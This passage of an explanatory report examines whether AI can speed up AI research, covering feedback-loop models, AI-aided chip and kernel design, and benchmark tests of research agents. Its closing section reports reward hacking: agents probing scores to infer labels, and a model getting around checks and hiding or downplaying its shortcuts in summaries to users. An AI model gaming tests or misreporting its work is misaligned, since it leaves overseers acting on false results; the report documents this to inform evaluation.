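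However, their test allows training time to shrink without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines what happens if it can't. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that it probably has a minimum. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, but they improve a small part of the system and soon stop producing gains. Loops that involve training a new model or building chip factories take much longer.

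Suppose each round of the loop takes at least a month and makes the AI 20% better. Once the generation time reaches that minimum, capability grows about ninefold a year, which is very fast but no longer accelerating. Ord finds this outcome quite plausible. If each round instead brings a larger percentage gain than the last, growth can keep accelerating, but capability can never become infinite in a finite time. A minimum generation time therefore removes the standard model's strangest prediction while still allowing a long acceleration as the loop gets shorter. Ord suggests that governments could make generation times measurable by requiring leading companies to report them.

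### Adding chips and money

Holding computing power constant isolates the effect of software, but real companies would keep buying chips. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, progress in one field of research also makes research in other fields more productive, and the extra economic output pays for more research. Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration alone can then sustain one together.

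In an example with invented numbers, 1% better software raises the rate of software improvement by 0.7% and the rate of chip improvement by 0.4%. Likewise, 1% better chips raise the rate of chip improvement by 0.7% and the rate of software improvement by 0.4%. A field's growth rate falls unless each 1% improvement raises its rate of improvement by at least 1%, so neither field could sustain its growth alone. When both improve by 1%, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

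Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that AI had fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. The infinity is an artefact of the equations, as in the simpler model, but the result suggests that a small amount of automation outside software research could have a large effect. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't show whether or when that will happen.

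The financial loop can also run within a single AI company, whose revenue pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still fund most of the spending. For now, the strength of this loop depends heavily on what investors expect.

### The 15% threshold

Most of these models describe what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

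1. The return to research, which is r with compute counted as part of the effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research effort from one more ECI point. This is the number they know least about.
3. The increase in ECI from better algorithms. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) has raised the index by about 6.5 points.

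The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Tripling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about seven points, so those seven points have to roughly triple research effort. Otherwise, the next tripling of efficiency will take longer.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's staff had reported working about four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

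They regard the fourfold figure as very likely too high. It comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and covers only people's work, which is one input to research. If labour and compute each contribute half, making people four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the increase is about 4% per point.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure could be higher. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain would have been about 6% per point at first and 19% by the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the returns are rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

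The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs have still only tripled each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold, and there are signs of it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation helps identify what companies need to measure, but the gap between 9% and 15% is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

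### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help it do useful work in the rest of the economy. A single capability score also doesn't show this difference. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue, so AI could keep getting better at making AI more efficient while its usefulness elsewhere grows slowly.

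This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but other kinds of work require data that AI companies don't have. Tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as coding and much of mathematics, would probably improve first. Ord makes the related point that even unlimited effective compute might not make a model good at work that nobody knows how to score.

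Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. But narrow acceleration could lead to broad acceleration. A system designed only to improve its benchmark results might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them, which could quickly make AI better at many other kinds of work.

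## Case studies of AI improving chips and low-level code

If AI gets better first at tasks that can be checked quickly and reliably, then circuits and low-level code should be among the first things it improves. Software can test whether a rewritten circuit still gives the right answers, and engineers can time a rewritten program. Google and OpenAI have both reported such improvements, some of them to the chips and code that run their own models.

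### How engineers make a chip

A new chip takes five kinds of work, which overlap in practice:

1. Architecture: engineers choose the chip's main parts, such as calculating units and memory, and decide how data will move between them.
2. Logic: they describe in a hardware language what each circuit does in every clock cycle, and software turns the description into logic gates.
3. Layout: engineers and software decide where each component goes and how the wires between them run.
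4. Verification: engineers check that the design computes the right results and that signals arrive on time.
5. Manufacture: the company sends the final design to a factory, a step known as tape-out, and engineers test the chips that come back.

Language models now help with logic and verification, while an older, more specialised kind of AI helps with layout. AI is less established in architecture. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), a position paper, proposes an automated system that would evaluate thousands of candidate architectures in weeks, instead of the months or years a human team needs.

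### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip works on layout. Each block of a chip contains some large components, such as memory units, and a huge number of tiny logic gates. AlphaChip places the large components on a grid one at a time. A conventional program then positions the gates in groups, and the layout gets a cost:

Cost = wirelength + p × congestion + q × density

Long wires slow signals down and use power. Congestion is high where too many wires have to pass through the same area, and density is high where components sit too close together. The constants p and q set how much congestion and density count towards the cost. As an invented example, suppose both constants are 0.5, and one layout has a wirelength of 0.10, a congestion of 0.9 and a density of 0.5, which gives a cost of 0.80. Another layout has the same density and slightly longer wires (0.12), but its congestion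 is 0.7, so its cost is lower, at 0.72. Reinforcement learning makes AlphaChip more likely to repeat the choices that led to low-cost layouts.

AlphaChip trains on some chip blocks before it works on new ones. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) describes a test on an open-source processor in which a version without this earlier training took 48 hours to approach the quality that a pre-trained version reached in six.

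Google researchers published the method in *Nature* in 2021. They reported that it took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area, whereas the experts could take months.

Other researchers could not reproduce this advantage. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that it often did worse than commercial layout software and simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that help. Igor Markov, who had co-written an unpublished Google evaluation that also favoured simulated annealing, reviewed the evidence in 2024. He rejected Google's claims and accused its researchers of questionable practices.

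Goldie and her co-authors, who had worked on AlphaChip, replied that Cheng's group had tested something else:

| | *Nature* paper | Cheng's group |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks used for practice | 20 | 0 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 |
| Manufacturing process | below 7 nanometres | 45 and 12 nanometres |

They added that Cheng's group had stopped training too early on all four blocks for which it had published full training curves. They denied any misconduct and said that *Nature* had investigated Markov's concerns and concluded that "there is little that actually needs correcting". They also said that a committee inside Google had found that the unpublished evaluation's data did not support its conclusions.

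The missing practice is a serious flaw in the replication, because AlphaChip's main selling point is that it learns from earlier chips. But the evidence for Google's claims is also hard to check. The blocks in the *Nature* paper came from Google's own AI chips (TPUs), and the team that independently reproduced the results worked at Google. Goldie and colleagues also cite a blind test from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. They say the software licences prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders can't examine the results. Both sides have interests at stake, since Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

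Google's continued use of AlphaChip is better evidence that it is useful. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multi-billion-dollar project, and say that the chip team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after they had beaten human experts' layouts. Their argument is reasonable, but adoption doesn't show how much better the layouts are, or whether the best rival software would have done as well.

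Even if Google is right on every point, AlphaChip shows only that AI can help design the chips that train later AI systems. It is not a language model, and it learned from a calculated score rather than human feedback. It is therefore not evidence that making general-purpose models larger and training them on people's judgements would enable them to design chips.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models. A person gives it a working program and an evaluator, which is software that scores new versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop modelled on natural selection, in which a language model proposes changes to some of the better programs found so far and the evaluator scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct programs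 with high scores go back into the collection that the model draws on for its next proposals. The system also keeps different kinds of program, such as short and long ones, because the search could otherwise fill up with near-copies of an early success and miss a better approach.

The language model can make many bad suggestions without harm because the evaluator discards them. This works for goals that software can measure quickly, such as running time, but not for the long-term value of a new network design.

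Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported several results from inside the company, including a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors go to waste, and matching jobs to machines better avoids some of this. The new rule had been running for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is a short piece of code that engineers can read, which makes it easier to check and fix than a neural network doing the same job.

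AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also made another kernel, used for the attention step in Transformers, up to 32.5% faster. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had reduced the time engineers spend optimising a kernel from weeks to days.

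The fourth result was in chip design. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked. The technical paper on AlphaEvolve reports that software used later in the design process independently found the same saving. A language model can therefore make a valid improvement to a real circuit, but the finished chip may have gained little from this one.

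A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use, including further work on TPU design. AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification (the extra writing to storage that a database does for each change in its data) by 20% in Spanner, one of Google's databases. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its models. This gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, but a model that experts have spent less time optimising probably has more room for improvement.

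AlphaEvolve fits the argument better than AlphaChip does because Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models. But people chose the problems and set up the evaluators, and automatic measurements provided the scores that guided the search. Google used human feedback to help train the Gemini models, but none of these results separates its contribution from that of pre-training or other kinds of reinforcement learning.

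### How much is 1% of training time?

A 1% cut in training time allows a company to do about 1.01 times as much training on the same chips. (Strictly, a faster kernel saves chip time without reducing the number of operations.) If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of 1.01 in:

365 × ln(1.01) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the saving equals about a day and a half of progress. A company would need roughly 110 independent savings of this size to triple its efficiency.

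If AI found a new 1% saving every three or four days, those savings alone would match a threefold yearly gain. But they couldn't all come from the same kernel. Making it 23% faster cut the time spent on it by about 19%, and since that reduced total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of training. Even eliminating that time entirely would have saved only 5%, so AI would have to move on to other kernels and, before long, to other kinds of improvement.

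Still, saving 1% of a very large training run is worth a lot of money, and the 0.7% saving across Google's data centres is probably worth more. Both savings can easily justify the cost of finding them while barely changing the pace of AI progress.

### Language models in chip design

The most detailed recent case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, designed for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI described its models' contribution in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gave the figures.

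OpenAI began using its models on the design in early 2025. The models proposed changes to the arithmetic circuits that do most of the chip's calculations. One new multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller and ran at the same speed as before. OpenAI estimates that together the changes reduced logic gate area by about 13% in the chip's vector units and about 10% in its matrix units. Tests on the finished chip confirmed that the changes worked.

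OpenAI then worked with the chip company AMD on important, already heavily optimised blocks of AMD's leading GPU. The models rewrote the blocks' hardware-language descriptions and used Synopsys design software to check that each block still did the same job and to estimate the effects on power, performance and area. These measures improved by up to 14% for some designs. OpenAI says this was about a year's worth of normal design progress in less than five months. AMD has used some of the changes in chips it recently taped out and is keeping others for future versions. Blocks from its next leading CPU improved by less than 10%.

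The 14% figure is the best result for part of a chip. Suppose it meant 14% less power for the same work. If a whole chip improved that much, the gain would equal a little over five months of the long-run trend in energy efficiency, which Epoch AI puts at 40% a year. But if that part used a tenth of the chip's power, the whole chip would use only 1.4% less, which equals about two weeks of the trend. 凤凰网 similarly warns against assuming that a whole GPU or CPU would improve by the same amount.

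It is even harder to tell how much AI contributed to Jalapeño's overall performance. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems on three publicly available models. OpenAI credits this to designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models. A specialised chip might have had much of that advantage even if people had designed every circuit. OpenAI also calculated work per watt from each chip's official power rating, which may differ from the power it uses in practice.

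Language models also write the code that runs on Jalapeño. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, though the gain for the whole model would be smaller. OpenAI also used its latest models to help add three models that were not in its original plan, and had them running well on the chip within two months. This kind of help could matter more than saving a few per cent of circuit area, because a new chip is of little use until it has good software.

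### Successes and averages

Most of these results come from companies describing what their own AI did well. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published a full list of the circuits and kernels its AI worked on, including the failures. Suppose a company tries 100 circuit blocks, improves three by 14% and fails to improve the other 97. It can truthfully report gains of up to 14%, although the average is about 0.4%. The companies' actual averages could be much higher, but readers can't calculate them from the reported maximum.

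The cases also lack a comparison group. OpenAI's claim to have made a year's progress in five months depends on an estimate of what AMD's engineers would have achieved without its models. A fairer test would randomly assign similar chip blocks to teams with and without the models, give both the same design software, and measure the engineers' time and the compute used. It would also check whether standard software would have found the same improvements later, as it did for AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit.

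OpenAI ran a more systematic test on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores. It scored 9,881 runs, in which models either improved the existing designs or designed a processor from a written specification. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score for improving each core, and its average on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. These averages include the runs that went badly, so they are better evidence than a list of successes that newer models are better at the task.

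All five models that OpenAI tested scored higher when they designed a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. The higher scores probably overstate their skill at original design, because the specification let them leave out performance counters and some extra instructions that the existing processors had and a real product might need. OpenAI says that future tests need stricter requirements, limits on area, and timing checks after the physical layout. Even with these changes, small processor cores would be a limited guide to modern GPUs, which are far more complex. AI agents have also improved training code in tests with fixed rules, which allow closer comparisons with people.

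### From design to data centre

Google's history with AlphaChip suggests that a better chip design can take more than two years to reach users. According to Goldie and colleagues' timeline, Google taped out AlphaChip's layouts for the TPU v5e in August 2020, and customers could first use that chip in 2023. Google taped out the Trillium layouts in October 2022 and made the chip generally available in December 2024.

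Jalapeño has moved faster. OpenAI says AI helped the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months by exploring options and shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification. The figure depends on where the count begins and ends. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting from the Hot Chips conference, starts the count at the first description of the circuits in a hardware language. OpenAI had earlier described the same nine months as the time from design to production. Jon Peddie Research counts roughly 16 months to tape-out, which must include earlier work, and still calls that unusually fast for a company's first chip.

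Better design software does little to shorten the steps after tape-out. A factory builds an advanced chip in dozens of layers, which usually takes months. Engineers then test the first samples, and a serious fault can mean changing the design and manufacturing the chip again. Companies therefore put a lot of effort into verification before tape-out, and they are unlikely to skip checks just because AI can produce designs faster. In August 2026, OpenAI had working chips but was still checking that they were ready for production and preparing the software to run them at scale. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems by then.

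Nearly two years separate the first use of AI on the design, in early 2025, from deployment at the end of 2026. If a project takes 24 months, including nine from initial design to tape-out, it would still take 15 months even if AI did that part instantly. The company would therefore get its chips at most 1.6 times as fast.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* points to another benefit of faster design. Chip architects in 2026 have to guess what kinds of AI models companies will be running in 2028. If AI let them finalise the design later, they could fit the chip to more recent models, so it would be more useful when finished, even if manufacturing took just as long.

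Larger quantities take even longer if existing factories are full, because new ones take years to build and equip. The chips also need data centres with enough electricity and cooling. Jalapeño is not designed for training new models, so even a large supply would help AI research mainly by running more agents or freeing other chips for training and experiments.

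## Controlled tests of AI agents on AI research tasks

In a controlled test, the testers set the conditions in advance and count failures as well as successes, unlike in the companies' reports on chips and kernels. They give an agent a research task, some starting code, and a fixed amount of time or computing power, and a program scores what the agent submits. In the better tests, experienced people attempt the same task for comparison.

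Tasks come in different units, such as minutes of training time or percentages of correct answers, so testers often convert the results to a common scale:

Score = (result − starting point) / (reference result − starting point)

An agent that improves nothing gets 0, and one that matches the reference gets 1. If the starting model answers 20% of questions correctly, the reference model 60%, and the agent's model 50%, the score is 30/40, or 0.75.

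### RE-Bench and the effect of the time limit

The best-known early test of this kind is *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024). It has seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making low-level code run faster. Sixty-one human experts made eight-hour attempts, and agents built on the leading models of the time worked in the same environments.

Whether AI agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time limit. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Agents could write and test changes much faster than people, but people made better use of extra time.

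Many tests from that period have since become too easy. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that they had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company dropped one of its own tests because models were close to the maximum score, and another because some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It also replaced the least informative problems in MLE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions, with competitions from 2025 and 2026.

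Some newer tests are closer to real work. *ARE-bench* (2026) draws on the sessions and workspaces of actual researchers, and *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends testing on reproducing published research beyond a single discipline.

### A repeated test of training speed

Anthropic runs the same test every time it releases a model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

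Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a gain in real training speed, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The code for an expensive training run usually leaves much less. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. A rise from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a very large improvement at this kind of task. The comparison with people is less exact because *When AI builds itself* gives a time for the researcher but no time or cost for Claude, and the figure of 4 is for one person's working day, which is far from the best that people can do. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants build on one another's work, the record time improved about 15-fold in about eight months. Still, an agent that does in one session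 what might take a group of people months would save a researcher a lot of time, provided the task has a number to reduce and a reliable check for errors.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious test, in which agents had to come up with the research ideas themselves. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. AI safety researchers care about this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

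Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small models that anyone can download. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to decide which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

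Gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the student's performance when it trains on correct labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% has recovered 23% of the 20-point gap, and one that reaches 79.4% has recovered 97%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, recovered 97%. Each copy had its own workspace, shared its findings on a forum, and uploaded its code for the others to use. Together, the agents worked for about 800 hours, which cost roughly $18,000.

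Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One agent trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them, and recovered 68% of the gap. Another estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, replaced the labels with better guesses and trained the student on those. Repeating this process recovered 78%. Wen and colleagues say they had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

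The agents' progress depended heavily on how people organised them. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Requiring agents to follow a fixed workflow, with steps such as proposing ideas, writing a plan and writing the code, also reduced their progress. Without a fixed workflow, they tended to run a small experiment first and commit to full training only if it worked.

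The comparison with the two researchers isn't quite even, because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the old ones. If the two worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. A larger human team with a free choice of methods would probably have done better than 23%, but it would have cost much more than $22 an hour per person. The agents' result is still a clear change from *RE-Bench*, where AI fell behind humans once the work lasted more than a few hours.

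The usefulness of the discoveries is less clear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods performed on new tasks, with changes allowed to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics answers and 47% in checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

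The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had recovered 78%, so nobody has shown that the best method would also fail. They suspect that a better way of getting judgments from the large model might have helped. They also think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. This is a more serious problem, because research on small models is useful to an AI company mainly when it carries over to large ones.

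People also chose the problem, built the data and defined the score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. One training run took less than two hours, and a server returned a score after every submission. Under these conditions, agents can make up for poor intuition by trying a lot of ideas, which they couldn't do if each idea took a month of computing time to test.

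### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 cases, the researcher had at some point taken an unhelpful direction before correcting course. Anthropic showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step.

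Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the increase is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic's selection of cases favored the models. In every case, the researcher's choice had turned out badly, so a model could often win by suggesting almost anything else. Some of those choices may have been sensible at the time but unlucky. Anthropic acknowledges this and ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those cases.

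Suppose that one research decision in five is a misstep, and that both percentages apply to the same model. Its suggestion would then be better than the researcher's in:

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 29% of decisions

The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, and a different share would change the answer. But 64% can't be the rate at which Claude does better than Anthropic's researchers in general, and the company doesn't present it that way. It uses the 129 cases as a fixed set for comparing models over time. They work reasonably well for this, though a judge from the same family of models might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

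A model that is right less often than the researcher could still help by pointing out a detour early, but only if the model or the researcher could tell which suggestions to take seriously. The test does not measure whether either can.

### AIDE² and agents that rewrite agents

In these tests, agents improve training code or a training method. An agent can also rewrite another agent's code without retraining its model, since most research agents consist of a language model plus ordinary code that manages the model's instructions, tools and memory.

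In 2026 the start-up Weco tested AIDE², a system that rewrites the company's existing agent, AIDE. AIDE solves machine-learning problems by writing many candidate programs, testing them and refining the promising ones. AI Engineer describes AIDE² as an outer loop that rewrites AIDE under a fixed evaluation budget. Each new version attempts tasks in machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and GPU kernels, and its results determine whether it is kept.

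*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, summarises Weco's own account. The system ran unattended for eight days and went through 100 rounds. It rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and ended with seven successively better versions. On three benchmarks not used in the process, the final agent beat a version that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

Weco took precautions against cheating. The agents could see one set of scores, but a second, hidden set decided which versions to keep. The computing budget for each evaluation was fixed, so a version couldn't win just by using more computing power. The variety of tasks made it harder to succeed by specialising in one of them.

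Weco also separates four levels of self-improvement:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can run the loop, but people improve the system faster |
| 1 | The loop improves the system more cost-effectively than people do |
| 2 | The improved agent is also a better improver |
| 3 | Progress keeps getting faster on the same budget |

Weco claims only Level 1 for AIDE². To test for Level 2, it put an improved version in charge of the rewriting. That version reached good results sooner, but its final results were no better. If later rounds followed this pattern, each would take less time without improving the final result, and the loop would run out of improvements. Weco has not shown Level 3, which comes closest to self-sustaining acceleration.

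An earlier system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, provides some evidence that improving the agent that makes the edits can help. It let a coding agent edit its own code and kept an archive of versions to build on. Its score on a standard software benchmark rose from 20% to 50%, but reached only 39% when the agent making the edits stayed the same throughout. Improvements to that agent therefore accounted for 11 of the 30 percentage points gained. The effect is real, but the benchmark tests bug fixing, where coding well and rewriting a coding agent well are almost the same skill.

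*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, found a mismatch between how well a self-modifying agent scores on coding and how much its later self-modifications improve it. A system that keeps only the highest-scoring version may therefore discard a better starting point. The mismatch also makes a high benchmark score weaker evidence of a strong feedback loop.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

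OpenAI introduced a broader measure in July 2026, when it released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) combines several tests of AI research work into an "RSI Index", after recursive self-improvement. Four of the tests appear next to the index:

| | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in OpenAI's own experiments | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
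| Writing kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Post-training a small model | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

The debugging test uses 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. The test seems realistic because the bugs come from actual experiments and a single bug can waste a lot of computing time.

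For post-training, the agent gets a small pre-trained model, one H100 chip, internet access and five hours to improve the model's score on a given benchmark. The result is scored on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, with the version that the model's developer had already trained to follow instructions as the reference. Sol's score of 50.3% means it recovered about half of the difference on average. OpenAI reports that the agents often relied on a narrow set of strategies, and that when they reasoned for longer, they sometimes tuned so closely to the evaluation that their results got worse.

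OpenAI's training-speed test resembles Anthropic's, but it scores solutions by the fraction of training time they remove. Sol's 9.7% makes training about 1.1 times as fast, while the best human solution, at 72.4%, makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up would score 98%. The models and rules also differ between the tests, but code with less room for improvement would be enough to produce a gap of this kind. Someone who saw only Anthropic's test could conclude that AI is far better than people at optimising training, the opposite of what they could conclude from OpenAI's alone.

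Datawhale's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula for the index. The index can't be a simple average of the four tests in the table, which would give Sol 47.3% rather than 57.9%. Sol's score also does not mean that it is 58% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The 16-point gain over GPT-5.5 is better evidence, because both models faced the same tests and Sol did better on all four shown. OpenAI nevertheless judged that Sol's self-improvement ability fell short of "High" under its safety rules. It added that the training-speed test does not show that Sol can design and run training at the scale of leading models.

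Outsiders can't yet follow the index over time. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its next major model, does not include the index in its results tables.

### Running out of hard tasks

Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability. Harder tasks would fix this, but they take people longer, which makes the human baseline expensive. Lee (2026) estimates this cost for METR in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost at least $480,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

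Testers can avoid this by comparing models only with one another, as OpenAI's index mostly does, or by estimating what a person would achieve. Both methods are cheaper, but they make it harder to tell whether an agent could replace a researcher or is only better than last year's agent. When a test has few long tasks, its results also depend heavily on which ones are included. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

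### Cheating

The agents in the study of weak teachers found several forms of reward hacking. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether their score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says that it caught and disqualified the cheating entries.

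Because agents could submit as often as they liked, they could still keep whatever happened to suit the test set, including lucky random starting values. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high, but most of it was probably real, given the 94% on new mathematics data.

The way testers count cheating can affect a result more than the model's ability does. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests of how long a task an AI can complete. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) regarded none of its figures for Sol as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

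AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with targets too high to reach honestly, to see what it would do. According to OpenAI's account, the model sometimes took steps to get around checks it expected. It often omitted its shortcuts from the message to the user or played them down, even though it had described them as cheating in its private reasoning. A company that relied on such an agent's summaries could base its next experiments on false results. People would therefore have to check the work, which reduces the speed-up.

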